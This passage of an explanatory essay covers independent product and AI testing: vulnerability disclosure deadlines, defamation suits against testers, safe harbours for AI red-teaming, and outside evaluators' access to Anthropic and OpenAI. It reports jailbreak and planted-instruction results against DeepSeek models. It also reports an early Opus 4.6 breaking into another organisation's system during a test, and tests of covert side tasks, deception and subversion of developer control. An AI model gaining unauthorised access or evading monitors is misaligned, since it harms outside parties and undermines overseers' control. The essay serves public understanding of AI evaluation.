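St. Jude had also paid an outside firm for a security analysis in 2014. Walker's *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* reports on a warning letter that the FDA sent in April 2017. St. Jude had left the firm's findings out of its own risk assessments, so the assessments rated the risks as acceptable, although the firm had found that several were not adequately controlled. The firm reported these problems even though St. Jude was paying it, but St. Jude could ignore them. Muddy Waters, by contrast, could profit only by making its findings public.

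Abbott later settled its case against Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so no court decided which parts of the report were true.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

A tester can prefer one result for political reasons as well as financial ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and the DeepSeek models did worse on most measures:

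- They solved fewer tasks, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- One American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost, on average.
- When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from their task.
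- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The US government had a stake in these results. Two months earlier, the White House's *AI Action Plan* had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, including whether they agreed with Communist Party talking points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose job includes promoting American industry, announced that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates". CAISI also relied on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models.

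Eric Hartford, who develops open AI models, called the evaluation a political hit piece and objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. His objection usefully corrects anyone who takes "security risk" to mean "spying for China". But it does not address the results on jailbreaks and planted instructions, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

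The jailbreak comparison has a different weakness. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers. It reached GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 through their developers' services, which can add filters of their own. CAISI was therefore partly comparing unprotected models with protected products. The 94% figure is relevant to a company that downloads DeepSeek's model and adds no protection, but less relevant to DeepSeek's own app, which may have filters too.

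Other testers had already found the same weakness. In January 2025 Cisco, which sells AI security products and so had its own reason to publicise failures, reported that DeepSeek's original R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek had the opposite interest, but in material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature* it also reported that R1 gave many more unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks. Bias is unlikely to explain a weakness that both companies reported.

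Cisco's test gives less support to Lutnick's contrast between American and foreign AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model with published weights, failed on 96% of the same prompts. Much of the difference CAISI measured may therefore have come from how much effort each developer put into safeguards, which need not depend on its country.

Of CAISI's results, those on political narratives most resemble a sponsored drug trial. CAISI may have counted correctly, but the government chose a question on which a Chinese model was likely to do badly. Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict what their chatbots say about politics, so the finding is believable, and it matters to people who use the models for news or research. But CAISI did not test how often the American models repeated misleading claims by the US government, so its result cannot show which country's models are more politically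 reliable overall.

DeepSeek's weights are public, so critics could check much of this without permission from either government or the company. They could run DeepSeek's models and American models with published weights on the same servers, with the same filters or none, and try the same jailbreaks on each. They could not repeat the whole evaluation because CAISI kept some of its test questions private.

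## Who decides when a finding is published?

Muddy Waters announced MedSec's findings about heart devices before St. Jude Medical had fixed the flaws. Most security researchers instead practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. They disagree about how long to wait and what to do if the developer never fixes the flaw.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that researchers should keep the details of a flaw private until a fix exists. Attackers can use published details, while the vast majority of customers can do little except wait for an update. The case for publishing is that a company has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw the public doesn't know about. In *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005), the security expert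 Bruce Schneier argued that companies able to suppress news of flaws would have no incentive to improve their products, though he still favoured giving them advance notice. The two arguments depend on different guesses about whether attackers already know of the flaw and whether the company would fix it without pressure.

### Cisco and Michael Lynn

In 2005 Michael Lynn, a 24-year-old researcher at the company Internet Security Systems (ISS), worked out how to run his own code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. ISS agreed to let him present the work that July at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. A patch had been out for three months, according to LinuxSecurity's *Should Michael Lynn have kept his mouth shut?*

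ISS and Cisco withdrew the talk at the last minute, and Cisco sent people to tear about 20 pages out of the printed proceedings. eWeek reported that Lynn told the organisers and his employer he would comply, then went on stage, announced that he had quit, and gave the talk anyway. eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reports that Cisco and ISS sued him and Black Hat the same day for copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets. Lynn and Black Hat quickly agreed to a permanent injunction that barred them from discussing the presentation further, but copies were already online.

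Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) maintains that the company objected to how Lynn disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. Cisco and ISS had prepared another version of the talk that covered the flaw but left out Cisco's code and anything else that might help an attacker. Cisco had a fair complaint, since Lynn had deceived people who trusted him. Cisco also described his research as a way to exploit known flaws more fully, and such a technique can remain useful to attackers after any one flaw is patched.

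The usual reason for secrecy was weak here because a fix already existed. Many customers had not installed it, and they had little way of knowing how urgent it was. Joseph Klein, a security analyst at Honeywell, was furious that Cisco had been unwilling to disclose the flaw in unpatched routers. Lynn's talk prompted Cisco to warn customers, which it had not done during months of handling the flaw privately. The day after the talk, it promised them a security advisory within a day.

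Lynn lost his job over his Black Hat talk. Black Hat's founder recalled on its website that he spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before Cisco and ISS dropped their suit. The companies' claims concerned Lynn's use of Cisco's code, so they did not have to show that anything he said was false.

### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gives the developer 90 days and then publishes the details, whether or not a fix is ready. Before adopting this policy, Google's researchers let developers set the timing for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months and some never came.

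In January 2015 Google's team published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Betz wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Errata Security replied in *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) that Microsoft had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier. Less than two weeks later, Google also published unfixed flaws in Apple's products, as Lemos reported in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (2015).

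Google competes with both companies, so they had reason to suspect its motives. Setting the same deadline for everyone is a good answer to that suspicion, and making an exception for Microsoft would have weakened it. But two more days would have done customers no obvious harm. The following month, Google changed the rule for everyone by adding a 14-day grace period for developers that commit to releasing a fix within that time (Google, 2015). It also stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and US public holidays. Under the new rule, Microsoft could have had the two extra days.

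As evidence, Betz wrote that when researchers report flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of them before a fix is out, and that the record is far worse for flaws published before a fix. He gave no figures, and the comparison may be unfair, because some flaws become public when attackers are already using them, and attacks on undisclosed flaws are hard to notice.

Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone able to do the remaining work could probably have found another way in. That is also an interested party's judgment. The two sides differed less in practice than in their statements, since Microsoft's own policy let it publish an advisory about another company's unfixed product if that company failed to respond.

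### How often developers meet it

Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero combines the first two rows and says that developers fixed 96.9% "under deadline". The share fixed within the original 90 days has hardly changed since February 2015, when Google reported that it was 85% of the 154 bugs fixed by then. Most of the later improvement in the headline figure therefore came from the extra two weeks.

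These figures do not show how long the same fixes would have taken without a deadline. Project Zero says that one company's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Many fixes used to take over six months, and the deadline probably helped to shorten that time, though both companies may have had other reasons to improve.

A fix also doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. Thirty days can still be too short when one company writes the faulty component and another ships the phone, because the phone maker may not know that it needs to act.

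Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial meant to close this gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the developer's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it contains no technical details.

On 3 November, the trial's 2026 list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* included 57 resolved reports. The team knew when a fix had first reached a user's device for only 11 of them, which makes it hard to tell whether phone makers have become faster. The list also named six unfixed flaws that were past the deadline. Five were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, so Project Zero does publicize overdue flaws in its own employer's products.

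### Is 90 days too long now?

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
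|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers patched. The real backlog is smaller than the last row suggests, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Many reports were also recent.

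In November 2026, Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change gives maintainers less time, even when they are overloaded. Anthropic reasoned that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw will not stay secret for three months.

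Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no rate. Some outside evidence comes from the security company VulnCheck, which found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). He could have attacked people well before the public patch. He argues for faster patching and releases (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

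A shorter deadline for publishing a flaw protects users only if it makes the fix arrive sooner. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding the flaw themselves. Over three months the chance is about 6%, so waiting for a careful fix adds little risk. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance is 49% (1 − 0.8³), and a fix after one month would cut it to 20%. But if the maintainer still needs three months, publishing after 30 days gives every attacker the details for the last two.

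Project Zero's list gives some idea of how often developers would miss Anthropic's new deadlines. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws Project Zero reported in 2026. Developers had fixed 37 of them within 90 days, including 20 within 45 days and 15 within 30. At that pace, more than half of the 46 fixes would have been late under Anthropic's deadlines.

Some developers surely could have fixed bugs faster. Samsung took at least 64 days for nine of its ten fixes, while the Linux kernel's developers never took more than 31 days. The developers of FreeType, a free program for displaying fonts, never took more than four. But FreeType had only four reports, all in April, so its speed is weak evidence of how a small project would cope with a hundred.

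OpenAI also expected AI to find many more flaws, but drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended because the company expected the bugs to be more complex as well, and maintainers might need longer to fix them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) still lets it publish without permission if, for example, a developer fails to act or attackers are using the flaw. This approach is flexible, but a maintainer cannot know when OpenAI will decide to publish, and so has less reason to start on a fix right away. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, is also wary of letting AI set the pace, and argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still has to depend on people and trust.

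Anthropic has left itself some flexibility too. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. In November, Anthropic admitted that it had still not published some serious flaws after its old 90-day deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

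No deadline covers another delay, the time between Claude finding a flaw and Anthropic reporting it, because the deadline is counted from the report. By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of the findings that went through this review. Some of the rest were duplicates of known flaws, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report others. If other models are likely to find the same flaws, the software with these unreported flaws is also at risk, and its maintainers do not know there is anything to fix.

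A 90-day deadline now looks too long for a serious flaw in a product with paid engineers. A volunteer project would probably benefit more from a limit on how many reports arrive at once than from a shorter deadline. No deadline can prevent maintainers from refusing vulnerability reports altogether, as curl's did in July to deal with their overload.

Project Zero should also check whether its early alerts are still harmless. They reveal less than Madhavapeddy knew, but some name a single small library, so an AI agent would know where to search. The team could give the alerts to one group of agents but not to another, and compare how many of the flaws each group finds.

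### The loudspeaker that wandered about the room

A tester who is free to choose the publication date may still be afraid to publish. In the United States, the main protection for an honest mistake comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Supreme Court ruled that a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Lawyers call this standard "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. Courts later extended the rule to public figures, and *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) showed how much it can protect a product tester.

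In May 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901, a loudspeaker that bounced much of its sound off the walls. The magazine wrote that individual instruments seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued in 1971. After a trial, the judge found the sentence false because the sound had moved along the wall between the two speakers, not about the room.

The judge ruled that Bose was a public figure for the purposes of this dispute, so it also had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The engineer who wrote the passage testified that by "about the room" he had meant "along the wall". The judge did not believe an intelligent man could use the words that way, concluded that the engineer had known the sentence was wrong, and ruled for Bose.

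The appeals court reversed this, and the Supreme Court sided with Consumers Union, six to three. It held that appeal judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge, and it found too little evidence in this case. The engineer had tried to describe an odd experience and picked the wrong words. He may have been unwilling to admit the mistake in court, but that did not prove he had noticed it when he wrote the review.

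The decision gives testers less protection than they might like. The Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that the actual-malice rule applied to criticism of a product, and expressly declined to decide whether it should. The rule also doesn't protect a tester who publishes a result knowing it is wrong, which is why Suzuki alleged that Consumers Union had rigged its test of the Samurai. And Consumers Union spent 13 years in court over a few words about a loudspeaker. A graduate student with a finding about a large company's product might reasonably conclude that being right, or honestly wrong, would not protect them enough.

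### Suing over the method instead of the finding

A company can try to avoid the actual-malice rule by suing over how the tester got the information. In July 2023 X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticised it for allowing what CCDH considered disinformation. X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reported for CNBC in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. But X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that anything in the research was false. One of its main claims was that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, data from the site.

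A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted CCDH to pay for lost advertising, and advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because CCDH's scraping had damaged X's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had argued as an outside party that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputation.

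X appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. CCDH has won for now, but other courts do not have to follow the trial judge's ruling, and it does not give researchers a general right to scrape. A company that claimed only the cost of dealing with the scraping might do better, and it could still close the researcher's account without going to court.

### Protecting people who test AI models

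Threatening to close an account is especially effective against AI testers, who often have no other way to access a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to test a model's safeguards, such as trying to make it produce forbidden material. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which did so most often, repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

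The researchers also described less visible effects, with some people choosing milder subjects or sharing their results only with friends. These accounts came from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so they cannot show how common the problem was. They also leave out anyone too worried to begin.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which include reporting flaws promptly, respecting users' privacy and keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, or to restore the accounts after a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues argued that someone other than the company should decide what counts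 as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, even in the protections they offered for ordinary security research.

Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Some months later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few companies had kept their 2023 White House promise to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

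In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else pursues claims over authorised work. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, which is useful mainly because researchers can check for it before starting. The safe harbour does not protect researchers from companies that have not adopted it, and no company can promise immunity from criminal charges.

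Developers worry that people with bad intentions will call themselves researchers. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent may be studying its refusals or may want a nerve agent, and most of the messages could look the same in either case. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses the protection, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming it.

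The case for deciding afterwards who deserves protection is convincing for lawsuits, where nothing is lost by waiting, but less so for accounts. If a company leaves a suspicious account open and the user turns out to be an attacker, the attacker keeps the answers even after losing the protection. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part, and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance seems the only sensible option.

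Anthropic already does something similar for security professionals, who can apply for a version of Claude with safeguards adjusted to their work. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and a company can turn down its critics. If an outside body approved applicants instead, the company couldn't do this. That body could also keep applicants' names from the developer until the test was over, so that a covert test like GAO's would still show how the company treats a stranger. Researchers who accept closer access under a contract may have to let the developer redact their reports.

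## What AI companies let outside evaluators see and say

An outside evaluator can learn far more about an AI model from the developer's internal records than from the finished product, but only the developer can grant access to them. It does so under a contract that sets what the evaluator may read, what the developer may remove from the report, and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. The contract therefore also limits what the public can learn about any disagreement over a finding.

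METR has worked with Anthropic under changing terms in 2026. Most of its reviews concern Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues for its own assessment of how dangerous its models are.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that a model able to do research on its own could advance work on weapons, or on AI itself, faster than people could control. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

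In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators objected to how Anthropic had run the survey:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to tick the same box.
- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and one heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
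- Five of the 16 people first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with people whose answers were reassuring.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the exchanges. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI progress could still speed up dramatically if a model ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

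METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months without a credible report that it had automated any dangerous field, and METR's own tests also suggested that it couldn't do so. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR wrote two versions of this review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. The versions differ in how they treat a miscount by Anthropic, which had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's published test results disclosed that five people had first answered differently, but METR learned only in private correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic had in effect counted the missing answer as a "no". METR called this a significant issue in the original version but left it out of the updated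 one, along with a minor complaint about the missing word "modest", because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. In both versions, METR judged the evidence inadequate for the conclusion.

METR rightly recommends that people read the original. Anthropic deserves credit for agreeing to a correction, but readers deciding how far to trust its next survey should know about the mistake and that it favoured the company. An outsider without METR's access could not have found the missing answer, because Anthropic had shared the survey questions and follow-up details only in private. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing.

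### Reasons that expire

METR has now accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in each of four reviews, and found fault with the company's case every time.

| METR's review in 2026 | View of the conclusion | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
| April: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
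| October: misalignment | Risk was low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November: automated research | Risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

A company spokesperson could describe these as four endorsements, and a critic as four complaints, without misquoting METR. METR can reject Anthropic's argument by saying that Anthropic has not shown the risk to be low, but to reject the conclusion it would have to say that the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed. Readers need to know whether METR rejected the conclusion or only the argument and, if it accepted the conclusion for its own reasons, whether those reasons will still apply to the next model.

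In October, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. A convincing argument about safeguards might have still applied to later models, but they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. In an invented example, a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A verdict of "low" should reduce that estimate only to about 8% if the reviewer gives that verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. If the reviewer missed a high risk only 20% of the time, the same verdict should reduce the estimate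 to about 2%.

The absence of known incidents can also be weaker evidence than it looks. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a test with a misconfigured internet connection, and Anthropic did not know this until August.

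According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such break-ins. It found the fourth after it began collecting transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, so METR's statement in March was still accurate. But "no known incidents" means little without a thorough search, and in this case Anthropic looked again because it was preparing for an outside evaluator.

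METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, discusses a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This information made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

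### The missing evidence in November

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. But the review depended partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR had read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

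Two weeks later, on 5 November, METR published a much more heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It also reviewed the August risk report's claims on the subject. The public version of that report described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

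METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, so nobody could have said with confidence that the models were below it. Anthropic could have published its doubts in August, but the public did not learn of them until November, 113 days after the date the assessment covered.

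METR's main finding was that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed, and the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

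METR also had to estimate how much of the increase was due to AI rather than other causes, such as hiring. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate as roughly 80%. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. At the same share, AI added 0.24 if the rate rose to only 1.3, and 1.6 if it rose to 3.

Readers can examine the benchmark part of this reasoning because METR published the estimate, its range and the assumptions that change it. They can't check the 80% in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it admitted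 that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic cut nothing from METR's October review, even though it could veto the review, but cut a lot from the November assessment. METR based the October review on a single document and called the review relatively lightweight. For the November assessment, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, so there was much more to keep secret.

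Close access does not always lead to such heavy redaction. Earlier in the year METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### What "employee-like access" means

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company and can see its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give them "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to quite different terms.

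Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive information, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it gave up the veto. METR had wanted this change since at least April, when it wrote that it hoped to limit companies' review of its work to redactions.

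Giving up the veto matters even though Anthropic is not known to have used it against METR, because a company with a veto can delay publication or bargain over the wording without formally refusing. An evaluator who knows this may soften a draft in advance. With redactions, the evaluator can at least point out that something was removed.

OpenAI chose four organisations for its first embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

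- **Access:** Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. It can also see selected tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
- **Pay:** OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace, but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff.
- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
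- **Redaction:** OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.
- **Appeals:** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly.

Transluce has said that its access is not employee-like. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions, using a standard format called AEF-1. This will help readers distinguish problems that Transluce looked for and did not find from problems it could not look for. OpenAI's power to approve staff is reasonable for security, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Transluce could guard against this by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down.

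The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models, though it may study at least one. If OpenAI's tests work well on released models but fail to detect deception in a newer, more capable one, the public report will include only the favorable results. OpenAI's staff may already be using that newer model, perhaps without the safeguards that customers get. The board committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will receive the complete findings. But for the public, the lack of published results on unreleased models doesn't mean that Transluce found nothing wrong with them.

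Apollo Research agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That protection is useful, although an unfavourable finding will usually include something a company could ask to redact as confidential.

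| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected tests and records | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| What the company can have removed | Certain sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
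| What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | Which requests OpenAI declined and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also covers conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents offhand remarks from making headlines, and OpenAI can be held to the statements it confirms. But the same rule can keep an employee's disagreement with the official account out of the report. Apollo can still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees may be cautious anyway, especially after the disputed dismissal of OpenAI researchers accused of sharing information with METR.

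Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. He was also doubtful about how independent Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would be. It will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety, which he thought looked much like contract work. The public will learn less from this arrangement, though it may still make the models safer.

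Government testers also need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute's good result for that model came too late to influence the decision to release it.

### "One part of one model's training"

Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the scope of Apollo's pilot less than three weeks after it became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports that researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's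 claim a mischaracterisation.

OpenAI's original announcement listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to assess most of these. Examining one part of a model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, and perhaps whether the model's reasoning revealed the subversion, but not what OpenAI's models have done while working for the company's staff.

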